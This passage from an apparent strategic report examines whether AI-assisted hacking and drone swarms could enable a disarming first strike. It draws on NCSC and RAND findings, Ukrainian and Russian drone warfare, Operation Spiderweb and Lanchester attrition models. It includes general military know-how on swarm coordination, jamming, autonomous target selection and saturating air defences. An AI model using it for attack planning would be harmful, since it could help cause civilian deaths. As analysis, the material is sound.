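### When attackers gain and when defenders gain

A backlog can build up quickly if AI finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. For example, maintainers who can fix 100 flaws a month keep up when researchers report 80. If AI raises the number of reports to 500, the backlog grows by 400 a month, even though the maintainers now fix 100 a month instead of 80. After six months, 2,400 flaws are still unfixed, and an attacker with a similar AI can find many of them.

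Publishing a repair is also risky, because it reveals the flaw to attackers before everyone has installed the repair. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 flaws that attackers used between late 2024 and mid-2026. They used 36 per cent of these within a day of publication and another 27 per cent within the week. The security company Rapid7 puts the share of exploitation that starts within a week at 71 per cent (Pogorelec, 2026). Both companies sell protection against such attacks, but their figures are similar.

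A recent example is OpenEMR, a free medical records program used by about 100,000 healthcare providers. VulnCheck published a batch of its flaws on 8 November and put deliberately vulnerable copies online in seven countries to watch for attacks. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the attacks began within 24 hours and that VulnCheck recorded more than 1,000 over the next 23 days. A hospital that installed updates once a month would have been exposed for most of that time.

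By then attackers were also using AI more. On 24 November the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the rise extends across sectors. According to the NCSC, AI lets attackers work faster, more cheaply and more persistently. But the agency also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The agents were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be quieter.

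The NCSC was describing criminals and other attackers who mostly use cheap or freely available models. A state with the best model and a reason to be patient might do considerably better. But if AI had already made it easy to enter well-defended networks unnoticed, investigators would probably have found some sign of it among so many incidents, unless only a few states could do it and they were very careful.

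Defenders may gain more in the long run. In a January 2026 report on four competitions in future warfare, RAND expects AI to help the defence, mainly by improving software before release. According to ScienceBlog's summary of the reasoning, an attacker needs only one flaw among the millions of lines of code a defender has to protect. If AI removes most flaws before release, the attacker has far fewer to look for.

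How much that helps against a first strike depends on whose AI is better. If an attacker has the same AI as the software's developers, the developers will already have removed most of the flaws it could find. An attacker with a better AI may find some they missed, and this is where a lead would matter most. But even a large lead loses value as the software improves, because a very capable attacker can do less with ten remaining flaws than with a thousand.

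Making new code secure does not fix the flaws in old code. Armed forces keep ships, aircraft and command systems in service for decades, and much of their software dates from before AI could check it. AI can search that software for flaws too, but somebody still has to repair it, test the repairs and install them on each ship or aircraft. RAND also warns that AI systems become targets themselves. An attacker who gained control of the AI that monitors a network could reach everything it protects.

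Attackers can also use AI more freely. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September Dave Chismon, a senior technology official at the NCSC, warned that defenders could not yet rely on AI that acts on its own, so automated defences would struggle to keep pace. A defensive AI that wrongly shuts down a hospital's computers causes the damage it was supposed to prevent, whereas an attacker whose AI makes a mistake can often just try again. RAND's forecast is compatible with Chismon's warning because the forecast concerns software that developers have yet to release, while the warning covers the next few years.

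### How faster access changes a first strike

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews nine common arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 further claims about its character. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, concludes that AI will strengthen some of these and weaken others, so there is no single answer to whether it favours attackers or defenders. He calls his judgements preliminary, and he made them before test results jumped in 2026.

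Lohn notes that a defender with enough warning can usually stop a cyber attack. This encourages attackers to strike early and to plant tools in the rival's networks beforehand. He argues that AI could reduce both incentives, because an attacker who can break in within hours has less to lose by waiting and less need to plant anything in advance. That could make a crisis safer, because the rival is less likely to discover hidden tools and mistake them for the start of an attack.

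In the Zero Energy results, the median time for a model to take over a network was about 15 hours. At that speed, a state could begin its break-ins after a crisis had started, whereas Volt Typhoon needed years of hidden access. But half the runs took longer, and in an attack on hundreds of networks at once, the early break-ins would have to stay hidden until the slowest had finished. AI might shorten the time in hiding from years to days, but even a few days could be too long if defenders are alert.

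Faster break-ins also leave the victim less warning. Lohn expects political signs of danger, such as public statements and troop movements, to remain as slow as before, because they depend on people and vehicles. A government could still put its defences on alert when it saw an invasion force gathering. It would be less protected against a cyber attack launched without a military build-up, but then no army would be ready to exploit the attack.

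If attackers became so strong that warning made no difference, surprise would lose much of its value. An attacker could announce its target, and the defender could protect it only by disconnecting it. Lohn notes that disconnecting it might give the attacker what it wanted without an attack. For example, an air force that took its logistics computers offline to protect them would have trouble flying. He thinks it is far from clear that AI will give attackers such a large advantage.

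His calmer scenario also depends on the attacker trusting its ability to find a new way in. In late 2026 suppliers were repairing flaws in record numbers, and each repair could make useless a cyber weapon some state had been saving. A state that expected to lose its existing tools, and wasn't sure AI would quickly supply new ones, would feel more pressure to use them in a crisis. The years when defenders clean up old software could therefore be tense, even if they leave everyone safer.

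### From one network to a state's armed forces

AISI's tests measure whether a model can take over one network, which is mainly a question of access. They provide little evidence about the other requirements of a disabling strike, such as concealment and lasting damage, and none about how military commanders would act after the computers fail.

Military networks also differ from each other more than repeated runs on one range do, and some have no outside connection. Lohn points out that this makes things harder for AI attackers, because leading models need powerful computers. However low the price per break-in, an AI agent inside an isolated network has to run on the computers it finds there, so it may have to be a much smaller and weaker model than the one guarding the network. If there is any connection, the agent could try to use a large model elsewhere, but the communication may expose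 it.

Lohn also warns that as AI takes over more work in critical systems, attacks may do more damage and recovery may become harder, because fewer people will be there to step in.

The danger is greatest soon after the arrival of a new model that can find flaws earlier ones missed. Its owner may then know about weaknesses in many systems while the rival has repaired none of them. Over the following months, other labs catch up, suppliers publish repairs and the rival installs at least some of them. To use its lead, a state would have to use the flaws it knows about to plan attacks on particular military systems before too many of those flaws were repaired.

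Project Glasswing gives some idea of how long that period lasts. Seven months after defenders got their head start, the ledger still listed more than twenty reported flaws for every one marked as fixed. The NCSC now advises organisations to expose less of their network to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). An office can often do that, but a navy can't always update a warship at sea, so the systems that matter most in a war may stay exposed the longest unless their isolation protects them.

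## What drones and drone swarms have done in combat

Drones, the other common candidate for a wonder weapon, have a much fuller combat record than cyber weapons. Armies have used millions of them, and outsiders can check many claims about them against wreckage, videos and satellite images. But most of that record is of drones that were not working together, even where news reports call them a swarm.

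### Salvos, group control and true swarms

Artem Veselov explains in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) that a hundred drones launched together along pre-programmed routes make up a salvo. All the coordination happens before take-off, when planners can time the routes so that the drones arrive from several directions at once. From the ground, this looks like teamwork. If defenders shoot down the ten drones assigned to a radar, the other ninety continue to their own targets and the radar survives.

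Under group control, one person directs several drones through a single screen. Software plans their routes and keeps them apart, while the operator makes the important decisions. An army therefore needs fewer pilots, but the drones still need a working link to the operator.

In a true swarm, the drones share information and divide the work among themselves. If ten drones sent to attack a radar are lost, others take over the job without an order. To pass Veselov's test, the drones must reassign tasks, adapt to losses and keep working under jamming, with repeatable results that matter beyond a single skirmish. In August 2026 he judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had passed it at scale.

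### How a true swarm works

A swarm can stay together without a central controller. In the 1980s the computer scientist Craig Reynolds showed that simulated birds flock realistically if each one keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their speed and direction, and steers towards the middle of the group. Drones can follow similar local rules, and if some are lost, the others close the gap.

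Dividing up targets takes more communication. One common method works like an auction. Each drone scores every target based on distance, battery and warhead, and sends the scores to its neighbours. The drone with the best score for a target takes it. Suppose drone A is 2 km from a radar and 5 km from a truck, while drone B is 3 km from the radar and 9 km from the truck. If A takes the radar because it is nearest, B has to fly 9 km to the truck and the total is 11 km. If A takes the truck and B takes the radar, the total is 8 km. Finding this better plan takes extra messages, and the drones have to repeat the process whenever one of them stops transmitting.

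The number of possible links between drones grows much faster than the number of drones. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and a thousand form nearly half a million. Designers therefore usually have each drone exchange messages only with those nearby, which relay them to others. Messages then take time to cross the swarm, and drones on opposite sides may attack the same target because neither has received the other's messages.

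Bandwidth limits what the drones in a swarm can send. If each of a thousand drones broadcasts a 100-byte message ten times a second, the total is about 8 megabits per second, which a good radio network might manage. If each sent live video at 2 megabits per second, the total would be 250 times as much. The drones therefore have to interpret their own video and transmit only the results.

Jamming is less of a problem for a tight swarm than for a drone with a distant pilot, because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance. If two drones are 50 metres apart and the jammer is 5 km away, the jammer needs 10,000 times the power of one drone's transmitter to match its signal at the other drone. If a pilot 5 km away controls the drone instead, the jammer needs only as much power as the pilot's transmitter. But drones that fly close together are easier to destroy with a single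 explosion.

Target recognition is a harder problem. Suppose the software recognises 95 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. In an area with 20 military and 2,000 civilian vehicles, it would pick out 19 real targets and 20 false ones. In a swarm, a drone that makes such a mistake may pass it on to the others.

Small battery-powered drones rarely fly more than a few tens of kilometres, so someone has to carry them close to the target. Larger drones can fly much further, but they cost more, and over a long route they may drift too far apart to stay in contact.

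The best-known combat example is Styx, software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. An operator sets the mission and the area, and the drones divide up reconnaissance and attack, change routes and respond to losses. Veselov describes three, eight or even twenty-five systems working together. Such groups are real swarms, but they are far smaller than the thousands of drones that would be needed to threaten a major power's forces.

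### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

In September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in and around Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region they had held since the 1990s. The war did more than any other to give drones their reputation, but it involved no true swarm. Azerbaijan used Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones, which drop small guided bombs, and Israeli Harop drones, which crash into their targets. It also turned old An-2 biplanes into unmanned decoys. Armenian air defences revealed their positions when they fired at them.

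By the ceasefire, Oryx, a group that counts military losses from photographs and videos, had recorded the loss of about 185 Armenian tanks and 26 anti-aircraft missile systems, compared with about 22 Azerbaijani tanks and 25 drones. Drones didn't cause all the Armenian losses, since Azerbaijan captured some of the equipment and destroyed some with artillery.

Azerbaijan's 44-day victory over Armenia is the best modern case of a lead in drones contributing to a quick and clear win, but Azerbaijan had other advantages. It had about three times Armenia's population, oil money to buy drones for years before the war, and Turkish support. Most of Armenia's air defences were Soviet-era systems designed to counter larger and faster aircraft. Infantry still had to take the hill town of Shusha in close fighting before Armenia gave in. Other countries had invented the drones, so Azerbaijan's lead came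 from buying them and learning to use them well.

Ukraine flew the same Turkish drone, the TB2, against Russia in 2022. In the first weeks, while Russian units were badly organised, it destroyed supply trucks and air-defence vehicles. Once Russia had set up its air defences properly, Ukraine could seldom risk the TB2 near the front. Russia had better defences than the drone's opponent in the earlier war, and more time to use them.

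### How drones spread along the Ukrainian front

Ukraine then turned to much smaller drones, mainly first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into the target using the drone's camera. Many use commercial parts and open-source software. By October 2025 drones were causing roughly 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties, according to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal. President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in the past year and needed many more. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* cites Reuters for that figure and also reports that a US plan to deploy thousands of cheap drones had fallen short of expectations.

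Drones have changed the war in Ukraine more than any other new weapon, but mostly by making it harder to advance. Livingstone (2026) found in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that Ukrainian brigades often have only half the soldiers they should, and that in some sectors at most 12 people hold 5 to 10 km of front. Drones, ground robots, mines and artillery do much of the work that infantry used to do. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, put Russian losses in the Donetsk region at 156 soldiers per square kilometre and thought that more than 200 would make further advances impossible. The 156 figure is a combatant's estimate of its enemy's losses and may be unreliable, but an army this short of soldiers could hardly have held its front without some substitute for infantry.

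Ground robots have also grown in number. According to AP, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said they had supported more than 20,000 missions in three months, including one successful attack without human soldiers.

Russia builds thousands of long-range drones of the Iranian-designed Shahed type each month, according to Veselov, and sends them with decoys so that defenders waste time and ammunition. On one night in September 2025 it launched 810 drones. Ukraine's air force said that it stopped 747 of them, or 92 per cent, but more than 50 still hit something. Such attacks kill people and wreck power stations, but years of them have not stopped Ukraine from fighting.

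### The attack on Russia's bomber bases

The nearest thing yet to a drone first strike on strategic forces was Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had smuggled FPV drones into Russia and hidden them in containers on trucks, whose drivers apparently knew nothing about them. The trucks parked near air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, and the drones took off from the containers. Zelenskyy said the operation used 117 drones and about as many operators.

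The SBU targeted five bases. The attack on Ukrainka, in Russia's Far East, never took place because the munitions exploded on the way there, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025). Janes quotes Zelenskyy as saying that the planning took "a year, six months, and nine days".

Estimates of the damage differ widely. The SBU said it had hit 41 aircraft and 34 per cent of the planes that carry Russia's strategic cruise missiles. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reported a few days later that satellite images confirmed 15 destroyed aircraft and that drone footage showed up to 23. Militarnyi's *Spiderweb Operation* counted at least 20 bombers hit, some of which may only have been damaged. Janes had put the fleet of missile carriers at 129 before the raid, so 20 would be about 16 per cent, about half the share the SBU claimed.

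Even the lower figures are a remarkable result for machines that cost very little. The Tu-95MS bombers that Ukraine destroyed can carry nuclear weapons and counted towards the limits of the New START treaty, as the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* explains. Russia can't replace them because production ended in the early 1990s. The Association found no evidence that the raid destroyed any Tu-160, Russia's other strategic bomber.

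But the attack would have failed badly as a disarming strike. Most of the bombers survived, and one accident on the way to Ukrainka spared that entire base. Russia's missile silos, mobile launchers and submarines were never targets. Bombers parked in the open are also the easiest part of a nuclear arsenal for a small drone to damage. A warhead of a few kilograms can set fire to a fuel tank, but it can't break through the lid of a missile silo or reach a submarine at sea.

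Russia responded by moving nearly all its serviceable Tu-95MS bombers to Ukrainka, the base that the raid had failed to reach, about 6,000 km from the Ukrainian border. According to The Insider's *Less than half of Russia's prewar fleet of Tu-95MS strategic bombers remains* (2026), AviVector, a Ukrainian project that studies satellite images, found in October 2026 that 24 of the 55 aircraft Russia had at the start of the full-scale invasion were operational. Twenty-two of those 24 were at Ukrainka.

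AviVector attributes only part of this decline to the raid, which it credits with destroying seven Tu-95MS. Three more were lost in 2026, two to later Ukrainian attacks and one in a crash. Most of the rest still exist but don't fly. According to NV's *Russia lost half its Tu-95 fleet since 2022*, seven are inactive, twelve have no propellers or are out of service, and AviVector couldn't find two. The raid may also have contributed indirectly, because the bombers now fly thousands of kilometres before each attack on Ukraine, which wears out aircraft that are more than 30 years old.

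Russia's surviving bombers soon resumed launching cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, though at a slower pace, according to Trench Art's *Ukraine's Smuggled Drone Raid May Have Knocked Out an 8th Tu-95 Bomber*. *Russia just accidentally crashed its first Tu-95 bomber in 11 years* (Axe, 2026) notes that a raid on 8 September 2026 needed only six bombers. The Ukrainian attack therefore did lasting damage to the fleet but left Russia able to use it.

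The role of AI in the raid is easy to exaggerate. The raid depended on people choosing the targets, hiding the drones, getting them into place and striking at the right time, which took eighteen months. The Warsaw research centre OSW (2025) describes an AI-based guidance system and calls the raid the first mass use of such weapons, but Veselov stresses that the drones were not acting as a group.

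### How autonomous drones were at the end of 2026

The autonomy of single drones has advanced much faster than the ability of many drones to coordinate. In the most common form of autonomy, a pilot picks the target, the software locks on to it, and the drone flies the final few hundred metres by itself, as the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes. Jamming the pilot's signal at that point no longer helps the defender.

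The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells one such system. It says its guidance hits the target more than 70 per cent of the time and makes FPV drones two to four times as effective for 10 per cent more money, according to InternetUA's *Лупиніс-10 отримав кодифікацію НАТО* (2026). If so, each successful attack costs at least 45 per cent less. These are the manufacturer's own claims, and results at the front probably vary much more.

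Longer-range drones can also navigate by comparing camera images with stored images of the ground, as American Tomahawk missiles did in the 1980s. The hardware is now smaller and cheaper. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russian autonomous weapons, compares the 20 kg control unit in a Russian cruise missile with the credit-card-sized computer that now does the same job in several Russian drones. That computer costs about $100, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

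With a somewhat more expensive commercial module, a drone can search an area for certain kinds of object and attack one without human approval. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported in August that Ukrainian investigators had found such a module in the wreckage, with readable object-recognition software. Molfar argues that even a 25 per cent error rate wouldn't matter to an attacker with enough cheap drones. That may be true if the attacker doesn't care which buildings it hits, but it is false for a disarming strike, because a quarter of the targets might survive.

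Kryzhanivska writes that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. Russia sent 29 jet-powered drones at the city in five hours, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія випустила по Києву 29 реактивних дронів за п'ять годин*. Zoria (2026) reported in *Russia’s strikes on Ukraine killed 24 in a single day* that Russian attacks killed 24 people across Ukraine that day, and that Kyiv had the most casualties.

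Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Zelenskyy, said that when Russia's target-detecting drones are jammed, some keep searching for a target until they run out of fuel, while others hit whatever is below them, according to Skuratov's summary of a Financial Times report, *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026). Stanovych's *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (2026) reports that jamming can no longer bring these drones down or redirect them, and that the missiles that work against them are all imported.

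This is a serious change for a city that had relied heavily on jamming, but the attack was not a swarm. Twenty-nine drones in five hours is about one every ten minutes, hardly a salvo, and there is no published evidence that they shared information. Ivan Luzghin, an analyst quoted by Kryzhanivska, thinks Russia was using the daytime attacks to test and adjust its guidance software, which would mean the system was not yet finished.

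Group control had meanwhile entered regular use for carrying supplies. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026), published on 6 November, describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software calculates routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click, and takes manual control only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries in a month. The ministry was still working to expand the system, and delivering cargo is much easier than attacking because nobody has to choose a target.

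Ukrainian officials and engineers describe a mix of human and automatic control, with people still choosing most targets. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard calls this "task-level autonomy". Another developer in the article said that both sides already had greater autonomy but did not use it widely, and expected it to spread within 18 months. The attacks on Kyiv suggest that this forecast was good.

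Valerii Zaluzhnyi, formerly Ukraine's top commander, predicted that by 2027 armies would fully or partly remove people from decisions about targets. Euromaidan Press wrote that whichever side mastered autonomous warfare first might win a decisive advantage. Zaluzhnyi's date looks reasonable, but a decisive advantage looks less plausible because Russia and Ukraine got autonomous guidance at about the same time, using similar commercial parts.

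### How long each advantage lasted

The war in Ukraine shows unusually clearly how drones and defences adapt to each other. An ordinary FPV drone needs one radio link for the pilot's commands and another for the video. A jammer can cut either link by broadcasting noise on the same frequency. Jammers spread quickly once FPV drones became common in 2023, and pilots began changing frequencies to avoid the jamming.

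In 2024 Russia started using drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries commands and video without any radio signal. The cable makes the drone immune to jamming, but it adds weight, can snag on trees and limits range. Ukraine copied the idea. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that by September 2026 fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. AI guidance also overcomes jamming, and needs no cable, although dummy targets may fool it.

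Soldiers also hang nets over supply roads. The nets physically block drones, so they work equally well whether a drone is guided by radio, cable or AI. Pilots respond by looking for gaps, waiting where the net ends, or tearing a hole with one drone for the next to fly through. Nets need constant repair and can't protect an army on the move.

Ukraine built interceptors, fast drones that ram or blow up long-range attack drones. They cost far less than anti-aircraft missiles, and by August 2026 Ukraine was using more kinds than ever, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine is fielding more drone-hunters than ever*. Russia responded with faster drones. Rannou (2026) reported in *Russian attacks kill 10, injure 107, across Ukraine over past day* that 52 of the 77 drones Russia launched on the night before the daytime attack on Kyiv were jet-powered. Ukraine is already working on ways to counter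 these, and Kryzhanivska reports that a Ukrainian laser has shot down a jet-powered drone.

The dates below are approximate, because each change reached some parts of the front long before others.

| Advantage | What weakened it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's TB2 drones, from February 2022 | Better-organised Russian air defences | A few months |
| Radio-controlled FPV drones, common from 2023 | Jamming | About a year |
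| Russia's fibre-optic drones, from 2024 | Ukraine built its own | About a year |
| Ukraine's interceptors, common from 2025 | Jet-powered drones | About a year |
| Drones hidden near bomber bases, June 2025 | Russia moved the bombers away | One attack |

Fibre-optic drones still resist jamming, but after a year Russia lost the advantage of being the only side with many of them. Copying a weapon was often quicker than finding a defence against it. A weapon that remains effective for years may therefore give its inventor a first-mover advantage of only a few months.

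A war can also be decided in much less than a year. Azerbaijan won its war in six weeks. If Ukraine or Russia had been able to produce a new kind of drone in enormous numbers before revealing it, the first few months might have been enough for a breakthrough. In practice, each side needed combat experience to make its inventions work, so it tried them in small batches, and the other side could collect and study the wreckage.

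### An opponent with no time to adapt

These time spans come from a war in which both sides were already fighting, had access to similar parts and were watching for the next change. They are weak evidence about a surprise attack by a state with a large technological lead, because the victim would have no wreckage to study and would not have months to put up nets.

No war has yet combined surprise, a big lead and large numbers of drones that coordinate themselves. Azerbaijan had a lead, though its opponent could have bought better defences in advance. Ukraine achieved surprise when it attacked Russian bomber bases, but it used ordinary FPV drones, few enough to hide in trucks.

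AI could remove some of the limits on a repeat of the operation. A true swarm would not need a pilot for each drone, and if the first drones destroyed their targets, the rest could move on to others instead of hitting the same wrecks. AI would help much less with smuggling the drones into position. An attacker who wanted to use 11,700 drones instead of 117 would have to build them all and get them into place, and each extra truck could give the plan away. In an operation that large, the accident on the way to Ukrainka might have exposed everything. The combat record isn't enough to determine how much larger numbers would help once the drones arrived. That depends on assumptions that analysts can explore with attrition equations.

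The record from Ukraine may also understate the danger to other countries. Ukraine and Russia have jammers, nets, interceptors and many thousands of people who have spent years learning to use them. Most armed forces have had no such practice, and many still park expensive aircraft in the open.

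## Mathematical models of large drone forces

No war has yet included thousands of drones that coordinate themselves, so analysts use equations and simulations to estimate what such a force could do. Many analysts build on equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1914 to describe how quickly two fighting forces destroy each other. Analysts can use these equations to work out when many cheap drones would beat a few good ones.

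### The square law

Suppose Red has R aircraft and Blue has B, and every aircraft can shoot at any enemy. Each Red aircraft destroys *r* enemies an hour on average, and each Blue aircraft destroys *b*. The loss rates are then:

- Red loses *b* × B aircraft an hour.
- Blue loses *r* × R aircraft an hour.

If R falls at the rate *b*B, then R² falls at the rate 2R × *b*B, and *r*R² falls at the rate 2*rb*RB. By the same steps, *b*B² falls at the same rate. The difference between *r*R² and *b*B² therefore stays constant, and the side that starts with the larger value still has aircraft when the other has none. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a force's fighting strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units.

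A larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. An army facing one twice its size must therefore be more than four times as effective to win, as *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out.

RAND's January 2026 report on four competitions in future warfare, by Burdette and colleagues, applies the law to a battle between 300 excellent autonomous fighters and 950 cheaper ones. According to ScienceBlog, the better aircraft have a ninefold advantage in quality. The smaller force therefore has a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the larger force has a strength of 950² = 902,500. The larger force wins with about 304 aircraft left, which is the square root of the difference between the two strengths.

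The larger force wins narrowly. With 900 cheap aircraft the battle would be a draw, and with a quality advantage of slightly more than ten the smaller force would win. ScienceBlog describes the better aircraft as killing nine enemies for every one lost, but under the square law they would do that only against an equal number of opponents. In this battle they destroy 646 aircraft and lose 300, a ratio of about two to one.

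The larger force also has to fight all at once. If its 950 aircraft arrived in two equal waves, the 300 better aircraft would destroy both waves and have about 200 left. A state that wants to win by numbers therefore also needs enough airfields, launchers and fuel to get nearly all its aircraft into the air together.

### When the smaller force wins

In a series of one-on-one duels, extra aircraft have to wait their turn, so they neither shoot nor draw fire away from the others. Lanchester's linear law covers this case, with strength equal to quality multiplied by numbers. The better force now has a strength of 9 × 300 = 2,700, against 950 for the larger force. It destroys all 950 opposing aircraft and loses about 106 of its own, leaving 194.

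The linear law also applies if both sides fire into an area without aiming at particular targets. A shell is more likely to hit something in a crowded area, so a side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's. This cancels the advantage a larger force would otherwise get from spreading the enemy's fire across more targets. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies the linear law to ancient hand weapons and modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

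| How the two forces fight | Law | 300 better aircraft against 950 cheaper ones |
|---|---|---|
| Every aircraft can aim at any enemy | Square | The 950 win, with 304 left |
| The same, but the 950 come in two equal waves | Square | The 300 win, with 200 left |
| One-on-one duels | Linear | The 300 win, with 194 left |
| Both sides fire into an area without aiming | Linear | The 300 win, with 194 left |

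Real battles mix these conditions. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes a combined version in which one side aims and the other fires into an area. This version might fit drones fighting a microwave weapon, because the drones aim at their targets while the weapon's beam can disable every drone inside it. A denser swarm can therefore lose more drones at once. CNAS (2025) judged high-power microwaves the technology most capable of defeating swarms. If such weapons work well in combat, the square law will overstate how much a dense swarm gains from its size.

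*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) notes that the square law assumes both forces are exposed to each other and receive no reinforcements. The law also leaves out surprise, terrain and retreat. In 2004, Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted Lanchester's laws to daily records of the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes. None of the basic versions fitted well or did consistently better than the others. The laws help explain why concentration matters, but they are poor predictors of who will win a particular battle.

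### What happens when simulated drones can manoeuvre

Simulations can include some of what the equations omit. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated one drone swarm attacking a valuable target and another trying to intercept the attackers. They varied the number of drones, their rate of fire and the range of their weapons, and looked for a formula that matched the results.

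Under the square law, the number of opponents a side can hold off grows as its rate of fire to the power of 0.5 (the square root), so a side that shoots four times as fast can hold off twice as many. In the simulations the power was about 0.6, so numbers still mattered more than rate of fire, but slightly less than under the square law.

That small difference would reverse RAND's result. Nine to the power of 0.5 is 3, but to the power of 0.6 it is about 3.7, which would make the 300 better aircraft worth about 1,120 cheap ones. Clark and colleagues didn't test a ninefold difference, and rate of fire is only one part of quality, so this doesn't show that RAND was wrong. But the winner of a battle this close depends on details that nobody can measure before a war.

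Weapon range could matter much more. When the defenders' range fell below a certain point, the attacking swarm became as hard to stop as one 10 to 100 times larger. The attackers were programmed to fly around the defenders, and short-range weapons probably couldn't reach them. Adding more drones does almost nothing if they can't get close enough to shoot.

The change from defeat to victory can also be abrupt. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) models 50 attackers against 1 to 70 defenders and finds a "critical defender count" at which the defence starts to succeed. That number depends on the weapons and on how the modeller represents losses. One version of the model even allowed solutions that relied on a physically impossible effect. A government could therefore be badly wrong in believing that it had enough defenders.

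### The jet fighter behind the ninefold figure

The figure of nine comes from the Second World War. ScienceBlog reports that RAND considers Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, roughly nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven American P-51D. By the square law, three times as many P-51Ds would have matched it. RAND suggests that a ninefold advantage in quality is probably about the most any side can get against a sophisticated peer.

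Germany needed much more than that. Its conventional fighters were outnumbered six or eight to one by April 1944, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Under the square law, making up for that shortage would require a 36- to 64-fold advantage in quality.

One aircraft is weak evidence for a general limit. The Me 262's combat record also depended on its pilots' skill and fuel supply, and American pilots often attacked the jets during takeoff or landing, when they couldn't use their speed. Losses in the Gulf War were far more lopsided, with Iraq losing about 100 tanks for every one the coalition lost. RAND's limit doesn't apply to Iraq, which wasn't the coalition's equal, but proponents of wonder weapons expect a large lead in AI to put other major powers in Iraq's position, and the Me 262's record can't settle whether they are right.

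### What it costs to win by numbers

In the past, a side that tried to make up for worse aircraft by buying more of them usually had to spend more in total. RAND thinks AI could change this, because an aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, and its owner doesn't have to keep training a pilot. RAND estimates that China's J-20, a crewed stealth fighter, would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie.

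If the J-20 were nine times as good as a robotic fighter, it would take three robotic fighters to match each J-20 under the square law. At RAND's prices, the three would cost about 64 per cent as much as the J-20. Under the linear law, it would take nine, at almost twice the J-20's cost. So the financial case for cheap drones also depends on whether they can all fight at once.

Prices may not stay low, because armed forces tend to keep adding features. CSIS's *Updating Augustine’s Law* reports that Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, expected a robotic aircraft to cost $25 million to $30 million, about a tenth of the original estimate for a planned crewed fighter. This is a bigger saving than RAND's, but both figures are estimates. If the price of RAND's robotic fighter rose by more than 57 per cent, three would cost more than one J-20. RAND warns against loading robotic aircraft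 with expensive equipment.

### How a defence runs out

Many drones are built to hit ground targets and don't shoot at other aircraft. The defender has to stop as many as possible before they arrive. If a defence can engage M drones, hits each with probability *p*, and faces a larger number N, then N − *p*M get through on average. Every drone beyond the first M gets through.

The table shows this for a defender who spreads interceptors as evenly as possible over the incoming drones, with each interceptor having an independent 90 per cent chance of success. The figures are illustrative. A budget of $200 million buys 200 interceptors at $1 million each, or 2,000 at $100,000 each.

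| Attacking drones | Drones that get through 200 interceptors | Drones that get through 2,000 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | Almost none |
| 200 | 20 | Almost none |
| 400 | 220 | Almost none |
| 800 | 620 | 4 |

Against 200 interceptors, 1 drone gets through in an attack of 100, and 220 get through in an attack of 400. A large salvo can therefore look like a wonder weapon to a defender that has prepared for a small one. If the defender had cheaper interceptors, the attacker would need 2,420 drones instead of 800 to get 620 through. At $50,000 per drone, the attack would cost $121 million instead of $40 million.

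Cheap interceptors usually have a short range, however, so the defender has to divide them among the places it wants to protect. If it spread 2,000 of them equally over 20 bases and the attacker sent 400 drones to one base, about 310 drones would get through. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) studies a related problem in which two sides divide their forces among several battlefields. A force with many small units could exploit the gaps left by an opponent with a few large ones, but in the basic game this advantage shrank as the forces grew.

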